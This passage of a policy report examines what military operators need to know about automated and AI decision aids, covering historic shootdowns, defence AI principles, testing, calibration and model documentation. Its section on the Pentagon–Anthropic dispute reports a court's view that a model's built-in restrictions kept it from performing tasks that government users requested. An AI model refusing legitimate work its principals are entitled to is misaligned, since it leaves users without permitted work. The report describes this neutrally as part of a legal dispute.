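Mode IV, the coded reply that should have identified aircraft as friendly, performed very poorly in Iraq. It had also performed very poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support for a robust fix. The armed forces therefore had evidence of this weakness before the war, though the Board does not say how much of it reached the crews. A single page of documentation could have told them how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. An on-screen explanation would have been useless without that page. If a screen had listed "no friendly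 reply" among the reasons for a classification, operators who believed Mode IV worked would have trusted the alarm more, while those who knew its record would have trusted it less.

A battery also had few ways to check what it saw against other systems. The Board found that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft lacked the links and the means of matching one system's tracks to another's, although people tended to assume that they routinely shared what they saw. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. No explanation of the battery's own output could have made up for this, but crews did need to know that when their screen showed no friendly aircraft, there might still be one that nobody had told them about.

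### Army and Navy practice compared

The official findings support only part of the contrast that Kahn and colleagues' account of the Vincennes encourages, in which sailors ignored a good system and soldiers trusted a bad one. The Army ran Patriot under a largely automatic protocol, so the software's classification came first and the operators had to find a reason to stop. On the Vincennes, people entered the labels, asked for permission to engage and turned the key. The Army's operators therefore mainly needed to know when to doubt the classification, while the Navy's needed to know which of several inconsistent readings to believe.

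The proposed remedies differ accordingly. For Patriot, the Board wanted more operator involvement and control, with matching changes to software, displays and training. For Aegis, Fogarty and Crowe mostly wanted to make the system's data easier to see. The Vincennes crew already had all the control that the Board wanted for Patriot crews, which suggests that more control may not prevent errors unless operators also have some independent way to tell a good output from a bad one.

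Both services made the mistake of using a system in conditions that its designers had not mainly had in mind. Fogarty found that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones primarily for the open ocean. In the Gulf, air routes covered at least half of the navigable water, and more than 1,700 commercial flights passed through one control centre in a week. Patriot's protocol was suited to large numbers of missiles, but its crews were working among large numbers of friendly aircraft. Lee and See would call knowing what conditions a system was designed for knowledge of purpose, and documentation can easily supply it. A crew might not remember it in the last minute before firing, however, and training probably matters more for that.

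Kahn and colleagues regard automation bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training. That seems about half right for Patriot. Training had taught the operators to trust the software, but better training would not have repaired Mode IV or connected the batteries to anyone else.

### How far these findings reach

Three shootdowns are too few to show how often any of these causes leads to disaster, and the sample includes only failures. Other crews may have misread an altitude or trusted a doubtful classification without consequences, but those cases don't prompt an inquiry. The Sides is useful because it tracked the same aircraft as the Vincennes at the same time, but investigators rarely have a comparison like this.

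The steady climb stands out to anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner, but Rogers was also dealing with gunfire, a jammed gun, an Iranian patrol aircraft and intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. Memory is also unreliable. One crew member firmly recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, but Fogarty's team found that the aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell. The tapes could not show what Rogers and his two senior officers had done at their own consoles, which was the evidence that mattered most. For Patriot, the Board conceded that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

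Each shootdown had several causes, and an inquiry can't rerun the day without one of them. Fogarty's view that Rogers might not have fired and Crowe's view that he probably would have are therefore judgements, and both men belonged to the institution under examination. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that officials faulted one officer for failing to verify what he told the captain. A Department of Defense memorandum withdrew the only administrative censure that Crist had reported.

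Finally, both systems followed rules that engineers had written. Once investigators knew about the range gate, they could describe the fault in a sentence, and the Navy could add it to a manual or redesign the panel. The lessons about default labels, hard-to-find altitudes and overconfident training should apply to newer software too, because they concern operators and their displays. But this kind of diagnosis may not work on a trained model, which has no written rules for an investigator to read.

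## What laws, directives and contracts require

No treaty in force requires a military AI system to explain its outputs. Since 2020, however, armed forces have adopted principles and internal orders on AI that contain four kinds of duty: explaining outputs, documenting a system so that others can trace how it was built, training its users, and testing it. Most of these texts include duties to document and test, and several include a duty to train users. Few include a duty to explain outputs, and it is usually worded loosely enough that a good briefing might satisfy it.

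Europe has stricter rules for civilian systems. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output, and the people who oversee them will have to stay alert to automation bias. Emergency triage software for a civilian hospital counts as high-risk, but a version made only for an army's field medics would be exempt, because the Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

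### Principles and whom they bind

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how developers built it, and requires data sources and design documents to be auditable. The "reliable" principle requires each system to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and the department to test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. The requirement to define uses may help operators more than the requirement for understanding, because testers have to write down a system's uses before they can test within them. An operator can then look up, for example, that a vehicle detector is meant for the desert, in daylight, with a particular camera.

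One of NATO's 2021 AI principles is "explainability and traceability". Under it, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and it mentions review methods, sources, procedures and validation by NATO or its members. These would help an auditor, but they do not require the software to show an analyst why it drew a box round a lorry. The principles are a political commitment, so allies cannot take each other to court over them.

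The British wording of 2022 is more demanding. AI-enabled systems "and their outputs" must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in ways of achieving this. In its commentary, the Ministry of Defence accepts that people in different jobs need different depths of understanding, which may include a system's purpose, when it should not be used and how it fails. The ministry also says that complete transparency about every system's workings is neither desirable nor practicable. In November 2024 it turned the principles into internal orders with JSP 936, a publication on dependable AI whose directive part is mandatory for defence staff. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for applying it, and they report on moving from policy to practice in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

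The clause most directly about operators' knowledge is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed. It says states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and the clause also applies to commanders who approve the use of a system but do not operate it. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

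| Text | Force | Explaining outputs | Documenting and tracing | Training users | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | Department policy | Not mentioned | Auditable data sources and design | "Appropriate understanding" | Within defined uses |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Political commitment | "Appropriately understandable" | Review of sources and procedures | Not mentioned | Within defined uses |
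| UK principles, 2022 | Ministry policy, with orders in JSP 936 | People must understand outputs | Ways to understand a system are part of its design | Depends on the job | "Demonstrably reliable" |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not binding | Not mentioned | Auditable methods and data | Capabilities and limitations | Within defined uses |

Nearly all of these texts call for "appropriate" or "sufficient" understanding, but none provides a way to measure it, so it is hard to see how a unit could fail the standard. An armed force could create its own measure by asking operators to name the conditions in which their system fails and comparing their answers with the test report, or by measuring how often they reject wrong advice in an exercise.

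### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has more force than the principles because it is an order to the American armed forces. It requires weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

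The directive is more concrete about displays, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and give feedback on the system's status. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Vincennes's transponder panel might well have failed to meet these requirements. The directive also requires realistic testing, and training in what the system can do. It does not require the weapon to show why it classified something as a target.

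The directive covers weapons, so most decision-support software falls outside it. A data-fusion program that ranks 200 buildings for a targeting officer is not a weapon, even if aircraft strike the first 20 that evening. The directive includes the 2020 principles in its rules for AI in weapons, so it requires "appropriate understanding" of the seeker in a missile but not of the software that proposed the missile's target.

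Just Security notes that AI in the war with Iran already advised on or automated steps before and after a weapon is fired. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. This would bring the ranking software under the directive, although someone would have to decide whether supporting tools such as weather forecasts also belong to the chain.

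Certain autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the deputy secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need". A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. Either no weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for any that had.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by early September) and to review it every year afterward. As of mid-October, the department does not appear to have published the update.

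### Talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the group of government experts that runs the talks added practical measures, such as limiting the targets, duration and area of an operation and giving operators appropriate training and instructions. Neither the principles nor the measures are binding. The group's 2025 draft text covers weapons that identify or select targets and engage them without an operator's intervention, so it wouldn't apply to software that advises a person.

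The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. In July 2026 Just Security reported modest progress and attributed the failure to reach the main goals partly to disagreement over definitions. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. It is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. A growing number of states want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

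The ICRC has proposed a rule that comes closer to interpretability. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because the rule covers only the weapon's effects, a developer could arguably meet it by thoroughly testing what the weapon does in different conditions, even if nobody could explain how its model works.

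The General Assembly has a separate discussion about military AI in general, for which the ICRC wrote its 2025 submission. That discussion includes decision support, but so far it has mostly collected opinions.

### Does verifying a target require understanding the system?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to ensure that those who "plan or decide upon an attack" "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 its Law of War Manual has instructed commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. Article 57 predates trained models by decades, and what it implies for people who rely on them is disputed.

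The argument for requiring some understanding starts from the word "verify". If a system labels a vehicle as a missile launcher, repeating the label does not verify it. The label is a reason to believe the vehicle is a launcher, but how good a reason depends on how often such labels are wrong in the conditions at hand. Someone who has no idea how often that is can't tell whether they have verified anything. On a more demanding version of the argument, the person also needs to know what in the image led to the label, because the duty is to verify this particular vehicle, and an error rate only describes vehicles in general.

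The opposing argument is that commanders have always relied on things they can't explain. Few know how a thermal sight turns heat into a picture, and an informant may refuse to say how he learned something. Acting on a source can be reasonable if it has proved reliable. "Feasible" also means practicable at the time, which doesn't require certainty. On this view, a model that has done well enough in tests needs no explanation.

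This works well against the demanding version, because all evidence about a single case gets its weight from experience with similar cases. But the error rate still has to be known, since tested reliability is itself a fact about the system and helps only those who know it. The launcher detector had 95% sensitivity and specificity, yet most of its flags were wrong when launchers were rare. A commander who had read only "95%" might think a flag was conclusive. So even if tested reliability suffices, someone who plans or decides on the attack has to know what the tests found and whether the test conditions resemble the current ones.

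The analogy with informants also makes software look a bit better than it is. An officer can test an informant with a question whose answer the officer already knows, and an informant who is out of his depth may hesitate. A trained model's output can be just as confident for footage from a city that was not in its training data.

The words "everything feasible" may create a duty to look at the evidence, however reliable the detector is. If an operator can open the image behind a flag and see within ten seconds that the supposed launcher is a grain lorry, checking is feasible, and a planner who skipped it would need a good reason. A display that highlights what the detector labelled as a launch tube could make this check faster.

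Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, who are often not the people at the screen. A commander who receives a list of 20 targets without error rates depends on others much as Rogers did aboard the Vincennes. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal called the duty high but not absolute, and expected commanders to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information on targets. If a model supplies much of that information, commanders presumably have to evaluate the model too.

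Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. Whether advisory software counts as a "means or method" is unsettled. A state that decides it does would have to study how the software behaves before fielding it, and the review could produce the list of limits that operators need.

### The American change of course in 2026

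In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes its aim of becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". The department must field new frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) within 30 days of their public release. A new board can waive requirements that are not in statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where obstacles should be removed. Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using systems imperfectly aligned with their users' intentions.

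The president ordered the update to Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dependence on single vendors, and warns that competitors are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. It also rescinds the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and the guidance attached to it.

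NSPM-11 does require agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test, evaluate, verify and validate it. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended use. These definitions are quite good, since they would separate the vehicle detector's record in the desert from its performance in a city. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. The memorandum has no equivalent term for whether anyone can understand that behaviour, and does not require explanations of outputs.

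Its duty to train people is similarly general. By early October the department and the intelligence agencies were to develop a curriculum that keeps relevant staff up to date on the AI frontier, "including its capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security". An officer who completes such a course might learn that image models often fail on unfamiliar terrain, which should lead them to ask better questions. But they won't learn from it that the particular detector they use fails in cities. The Political Declaration, by contrast, refers to the limitations of "those systems", meaning the ones people use.

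Another clause bars suppliers from being able to materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would partly solve the problem of silent remote updates, provided that whoever approves a change also tells the operators. A separate instruction, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, took effect in September. It requires the department's software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. The instruction is about how programmers use AI to write software, but targeting software would benefit from the same kind of record.

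*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, accuses NSPM-11 of paying lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. A more important objection for operators is that moving faster leaves less time for testing. But Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI and effective AI should count as the same thing, and that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits.

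Both sides have a point about the 30-day target. An operator who always follows a detector benefits from getting a more accurate model quickly. But an operator who has learned to follow the old model only in the desert can do worse with a new one until someone explains the change, as in the earlier example. The case for speed is therefore strongest where operators never knew the old model's limits, and frequent replacement makes it likely that they won't learn the limits of any model. A compromise would be to release new models quickly for drafting and summarizing, where people can correct mistakes, and more slowly for tasks that feed into strikes.

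### Staff and plans for responsible AI

The department already had guidance on much of this. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI. One of them, on the trust of the troops who use it, calls for training and for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, user feedback and measures of an algorithm's confidence. Alissa Czyz reviewed the department's progress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. She told KJZZ that the tenets are ultimately a memo, not a department instruction.

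GAO published the review on 14 October 2026. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, and the division responsible had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. Its working council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority, and that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganization. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed with both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

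GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. KJZZ reports that officials had identified risks in using six of the ten in operations. Testing is meant to find risks, and the teams on the other four may not have looked as hard, so this is not necessarily bad news. More worrying, three officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. Without monitoring, if an enemy changed its camouflage, operators might not notice that the system was failing until after a run of bad strikes. Four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

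GAO selected these ten from the department's more than 300 AI projects, so their answers cannot be generalized to all of them. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

An older GAO recommendation, that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, also remains open. The department planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and it had provided no further update by September 2025. Until it identifies this workforce, it will have trouble showing that it has trained its members.

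### The dispute with Anthropic

Contracts can settle questions that the directives leave open, such as which test results a supplier must hand over and how the buyer may use the model. In 2026 the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic disagreed about the permitted uses of Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and the dispute ended in court.

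Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The Pentagon worried that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's view that, because restrictions in Claude had already kept it from performing tasks that government users requested, the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on it might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for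 an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. In August a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety.

The two sides also disagreed about who decides how the military may use Claude. The department holds that the government chooses among lawful uses and a supplier has no place in the chain of command. Anthropic claimed the right to refuse uses for which it considered its product unfit. A developer sees its model's errors across many tasks, while the armed forces know the mission, the enemy and what other checks are in place. Neither ruling depended on how often Claude makes mistakes in any military task.

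NSPM-11 adopts the department's position for future contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of a system that troops depend on. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as aimed at suppliers that limit government use. The memorandum's policies also cover reliability and testing, so an agency could presumably use the same clause against a supplier whose models keep failing in the field.

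A model can fail an operator by refusing a task or by doing it badly. Refusals are easier to deal with because the operator sees them happen, and a contract could require the supplier to list in advance the tasks its model will decline. No supplier can list every vehicle its model will mislabel, so a contract would have to require error rates, the conditions in which the supplier measured them, and notice of any change.

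## What testing and documentation can tell operators

Before anyone can give operators an error rate, testers have to decide what counts as an error and which conditions to test. If the vehicle detector in the earlier examples has to draw a box round every military vehicle in drone footage, the testers must decide whether a burnt-out tank counts and whether a box round half a lorry is correct. They list the conditions that could affect the result, such as terrain, light, altitude and camera. They then collect footage in each condition, ask people who haven't seen the detector's output to label the vehicles, and count the errors separately for each condition. Someone with authority over the unit then decides where the unit may use the detector, based on the mission as well as the test results.

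A test with few cases gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose the detector gets 11 of 20 city clips right, or 55%. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. The operator working alone was right 72% of the time, so this test can't show whether to follow the detector in a city. If it scored 55% on 400 clips, the plausible range would be 50% to 60%, and the operator would know to ignore it. The 400 clips need to show separate scenes, because 400 frames of the same lorry are closer to one case. Even a perfect score can mislead, because a detector that misses 3% of launchers still has about a one in 20 chance of finding all 100 launchers in a test.

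Four terrains, three kinds of light, three altitudes and two cameras make 72 combinations. Testing each with 400 labelled clips would take 28,800 clips. Few programmes could produce that many, so testers choose the combinations they expect to matter and should record the rest as untested. Probasco and colleagues want testers to vary the operating conditions and tell users which ones the system handled well or badly.

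### The Air Force's missile detector

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described what can happen when a system is used outside the conditions it was tested in. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, in which it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its confidence was 90%.

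The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so the result doesn't show which change caused the errors. A test that changed one at a time would have been more useful to operators. If the new sensor caused most of the errors, for example, a unit could keep the old one without restricting its viewing angle. Simpson also didn't say how many cases were tested, and he may have meant either that 25% of the program's detections were right or that it found 25% of the missiles. The figures come from an official's remark about one experiment and shouldn't be used as a typical error rate.

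The mismatch between 25% and 90% is still a clear example of lost calibration. Simpson did not explain how the program calculated its confidence, but many image models give each possible label a score and convert the scores into percentages. With only two labels, "missile" and "not a missile", a common formula is

confidence in "missile" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the missile score minus the other score. If d is 2.2, the confidence is 90%. Suppose the model has learned from oblique images that a long, bright shape usually means a missile. Seen from above, a fuel tanker may have the same shape and produce the same score, so the display still shows 90%. Nothing in the formula measures whether the image resembles those the model learned from.

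P(the answer is right | the stated confidence is 90%) was about 0.9 under the old conditions, if the program was calibrated there, and about 0.25 under the new ones. An operator who believed the display would expect 10 errors in 100 such outputs and get 75. Testers could correct the figure by fitting a new conversion from scores to percentages, but they would need labelled images from the new conditions, and if they had those, they would already know about the problem. A simpler safeguard is to have the software hide the confidence figure when the camera or angle is outside the tested range. This wouldn't catch a new kind of decoy filmed by the usual camera from the usual angle.

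Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. More data would help, but as Defense One points out, Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians are. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images. If testers also use artificial images, they risk repeating the developers' mistakes about what the real missile looks like and passing a detector that may fail to recognize it.

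### Testing operators with the system

Testers can do all of this without an operator present. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that military testing has concentrated on the technology's performance and neglected how it works together with operators. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) offers one framework for testing an AI component inside a larger system and another for testing human-systems integration, meaning how well the equipment suits its users and their task. The frameworks are guides to what a test strategy should consider, so a programme presumably still has to choose its own measures and pass marks. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, among the things testers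 should examine early to avoid costly rework.

To measure what operators understand, testers could show them clips without the detector's output and ask how likely the detector is to be right on each. If operators expect it to be right 85% of the time in cities, where tests found 55%, they have missed a limit that the testers know about, and better training or documentation might correct this. If they give the right figure but still accept most of the wrong boxes, another briefing probably won't help, and designers should look at the display or at how much time operators have for each decision. Testers could also switch to an unfamiliar camera halfway through an exercise and see how long operators take to notice that the boxes have become less accurate.

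CDAO also asks organisations how they "document and communicate evaluation results". A programme could answer this with a report to headquarters that operators might never see.

### Model cards, data sheets and system cards

Software developers already have standard formats for such documents. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. A developer might fill in its nine parts for the vehicle detector as follows.

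| Part of the card | Entry for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date and type of model |
| Intended use | Marking vehicles for an analyst to check, but not telling friend from enemy |
| Factors | Terrain, light, altitude and camera |
| Metrics | Share of vehicles missed and share of boxes that are wrong |
| Evaluation data | Where the test footage came from and why the testers chose it |
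| Training data | The same for the footage the model learned from |
| Quantitative analyses | Errors for each factor, and for combinations such as dusk with a low camera |
| Ethical considerations | The risk of marking ambulances or school buses |
| Caveats and recommendations | Conditions nobody has tested, and tests still to do |

The quantitative analyses are the most useful part for an operator, and a developer who reports only an average leaves them out.

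A data sheet describes a data set rather than a model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the data sheet in 2018, with questions about why the data set was created, what it contains, how it was collected, how it was cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it. The contents and collection sections could show that all the footage was shot in summer. The labelling section matters more than usual for missile launchers, because the people who labelled the images may have been guessing too.

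Developers of large language models publish system cards with many of their major releases. These cover the whole product, including filters and other safeguards around the model. The cards have no standard format, but most describe the training in general terms, report tests of the model's abilities and of dangerous uses, show how it responds to harmful requests, and explain why the developer considered it safe to release. An intelligence officer would learn little from a system card about how often the model omits a crucial detail when summarising intercepted messages.

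No system card seems to be public for the language models that run on classified American networks, although the Pentagon may have received documentation privately. A card written for a model's public version would be an unreliable guide to a version that refuses different requests or works with different documents and tools. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, raises a similar concern about the commercial tools used in Ukraine, which may not have had adequate testing for defence.

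All these formats suit developers, buyers and auditors better than someone on watch. An operator's card for an invented detector might fit in one paragraph:

> Vehicle detector 3.2 draws boxes around possible military vehicles in daylight video from the Type B camera, at 500 to 1,500 metres. It cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. In open desert, it missed 6 of every 100 military vehicles, and 10 of every 100 boxes were wrong. In farmland, it missed 19 of every 100, and 12 of every 100 boxes were wrong. In towns, it missed 38 of every 100, and 45 of every 100 boxes were wrong, so do not use it there. In these tests, one vehicle in five was military. Where military vehicles are rarer, expect a larger share of the boxes to be wrong. Nobody has tested the detector at night, in snow or smoke, or against decoys. Outside open desert, ignore its confidence figures. Once an hour, check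 ten boxes with another sensor. Stop using the detector and call the watch officer if three or more are wrong, or if the camera or software version changes.

The stop condition is a compromise between stopping a detector that is working as expected and missing one that has got worse. In the desert, where one box in ten is wrong, about 7% of the hourly checks would stop the detector by chance. If three-quarters of the boxes were wrong, which is one possible reading of the Air Force figure, a check would almost certainly stop it. But if the share of wrong boxes only doubled to 20%, about two checks in three would still pass. Checking boxes also can't reveal vehicles that the detector has started to miss. Someone has to search some of the footage without the detector to find those.

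### Why one test is not enough for a language model

A vehicle detector does one task, while a language model may do several, such as summarising reports and comparing river crossings. Each task needs its own test cases and its own definition of an error. Probasco and colleagues would limit a language model to a defined set of tasks that someone has tested, but even a limited set is hard to test. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), a study for the Pentagon, concluded that testing generative AI needs more research on measures, data sets and how to weigh results from tasks whose objectives may compete.

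Researchers have begun to build military test sets. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. It measured how often the models answered correctly and how often they refused, and reported critical gaps. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945. Reliability depended partly on how complete the information was and partly on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware. A unit that runs a quantized model in a vehicle therefore shouldn't rely on test results for the full model.

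Fabricated answers need a separate test. The US Air Force has encountered them in its own targeting trials, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. *HalluLens* (2025) tested 13 models that were available in 2024, several of them small, and found that they hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85% of the short factual questions they tried to answer. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks cites the study to warn that frontier models hallucinate on that share of short factual questions, but the figure doesn't cover newer models or questions that a model declined to answer.

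Refusals change the comparison considerably. In the *HalluLens* test, GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and got 45% of the others wrong, or about 43 false answers per 100 questions. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong, or about 12 false answers per 100. GPT-4o also gave more right answers, 53 per 100 against 32. An officer who can look things up elsewhere would be safer with Llama, while one with no other source might prefer GPT-4o despite its errors. The questions tested recall of Wikipedia. Contradicting a report it was given is a different kind of error for a model, so a low rate of false answers on this test wouldn't show that its summaries are safe.

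Repeating a test also matters, because the same model can succeed on a task once and fail the next time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents, meaning that the models used tools to carry out tasks. There were 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The models tried each task five times, and the researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. Their consistency score for one task is

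(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores only 0.36. It would probably pass a single test, but if each attempt has an independent 80% chance, it would complete five in a row only about a third of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Even the newest models they tested were only modestly consistent, and many were sensitive to rewording, although the models handled failing tools better than rewording. The models' stated confidence had become better calibrated, but on the general research tasks they had not improved at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An operator could therefore trust the average confidence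 figure and still not know which answers to check.

The tasks were civilian, with one software set-up per benchmark and no adversary, so the scores don't apply to targeting. The study also shows that a faulty test can make a model look worse than it is. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. After the team removed those tasks, the models looked better calibrated, because some of their confident, correct work was no longer scored as failure against a wrong answer key. Military testers face the same difficulty when they can't be sure what was under a camouflage net.

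Rabanser and colleagues accept that an assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be useful if a person reviews its work. In military use, its usefulness depends on whether that person can check the work. An officer with an hour can compare a one-page summary with the reports it is based on, but has no similar way to check a forecast of what the enemy will do tomorrow.

A test before fielding covers one version of the model, connected to particular tools, on one date. War on the Rocks notes that suppliers update frontier models every few months. An armed force could therefore hold a set of test cases for each permitted task, kept private so that suppliers cannot train the model on them. It could run each case several times in different wordings, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or the unit changes its data. It should compare the results for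 each task as well as the average.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

This kind of testing needs people, but the Pentagon has cut back the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees tests where troops try equipment in realistic conditions. Even before the cuts, in 2023, DOT&E warned that the armed forces might field AI before anyone could define adequate tests of its limits. The same year, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* listed the testing workforce and human-systems integration among the Air Force's shortcomings.

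In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink, arguing that it had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per post still rose from about three to nearly four.

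GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to one contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The review covers weapons in general, not AI. Because DOT&E oversees tests that others largely run, the cuts don't show that testing of AI has stopped, but they leave fewer independent people to check whether it was good enough.

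The Pentagon relies on suppliers' own benchmarks, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article cites one public comparison from military use. As of 2024, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Maven may have improved a great deal since, but according to the article, the department has no independent way to measure that.

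### What operators may still not learn

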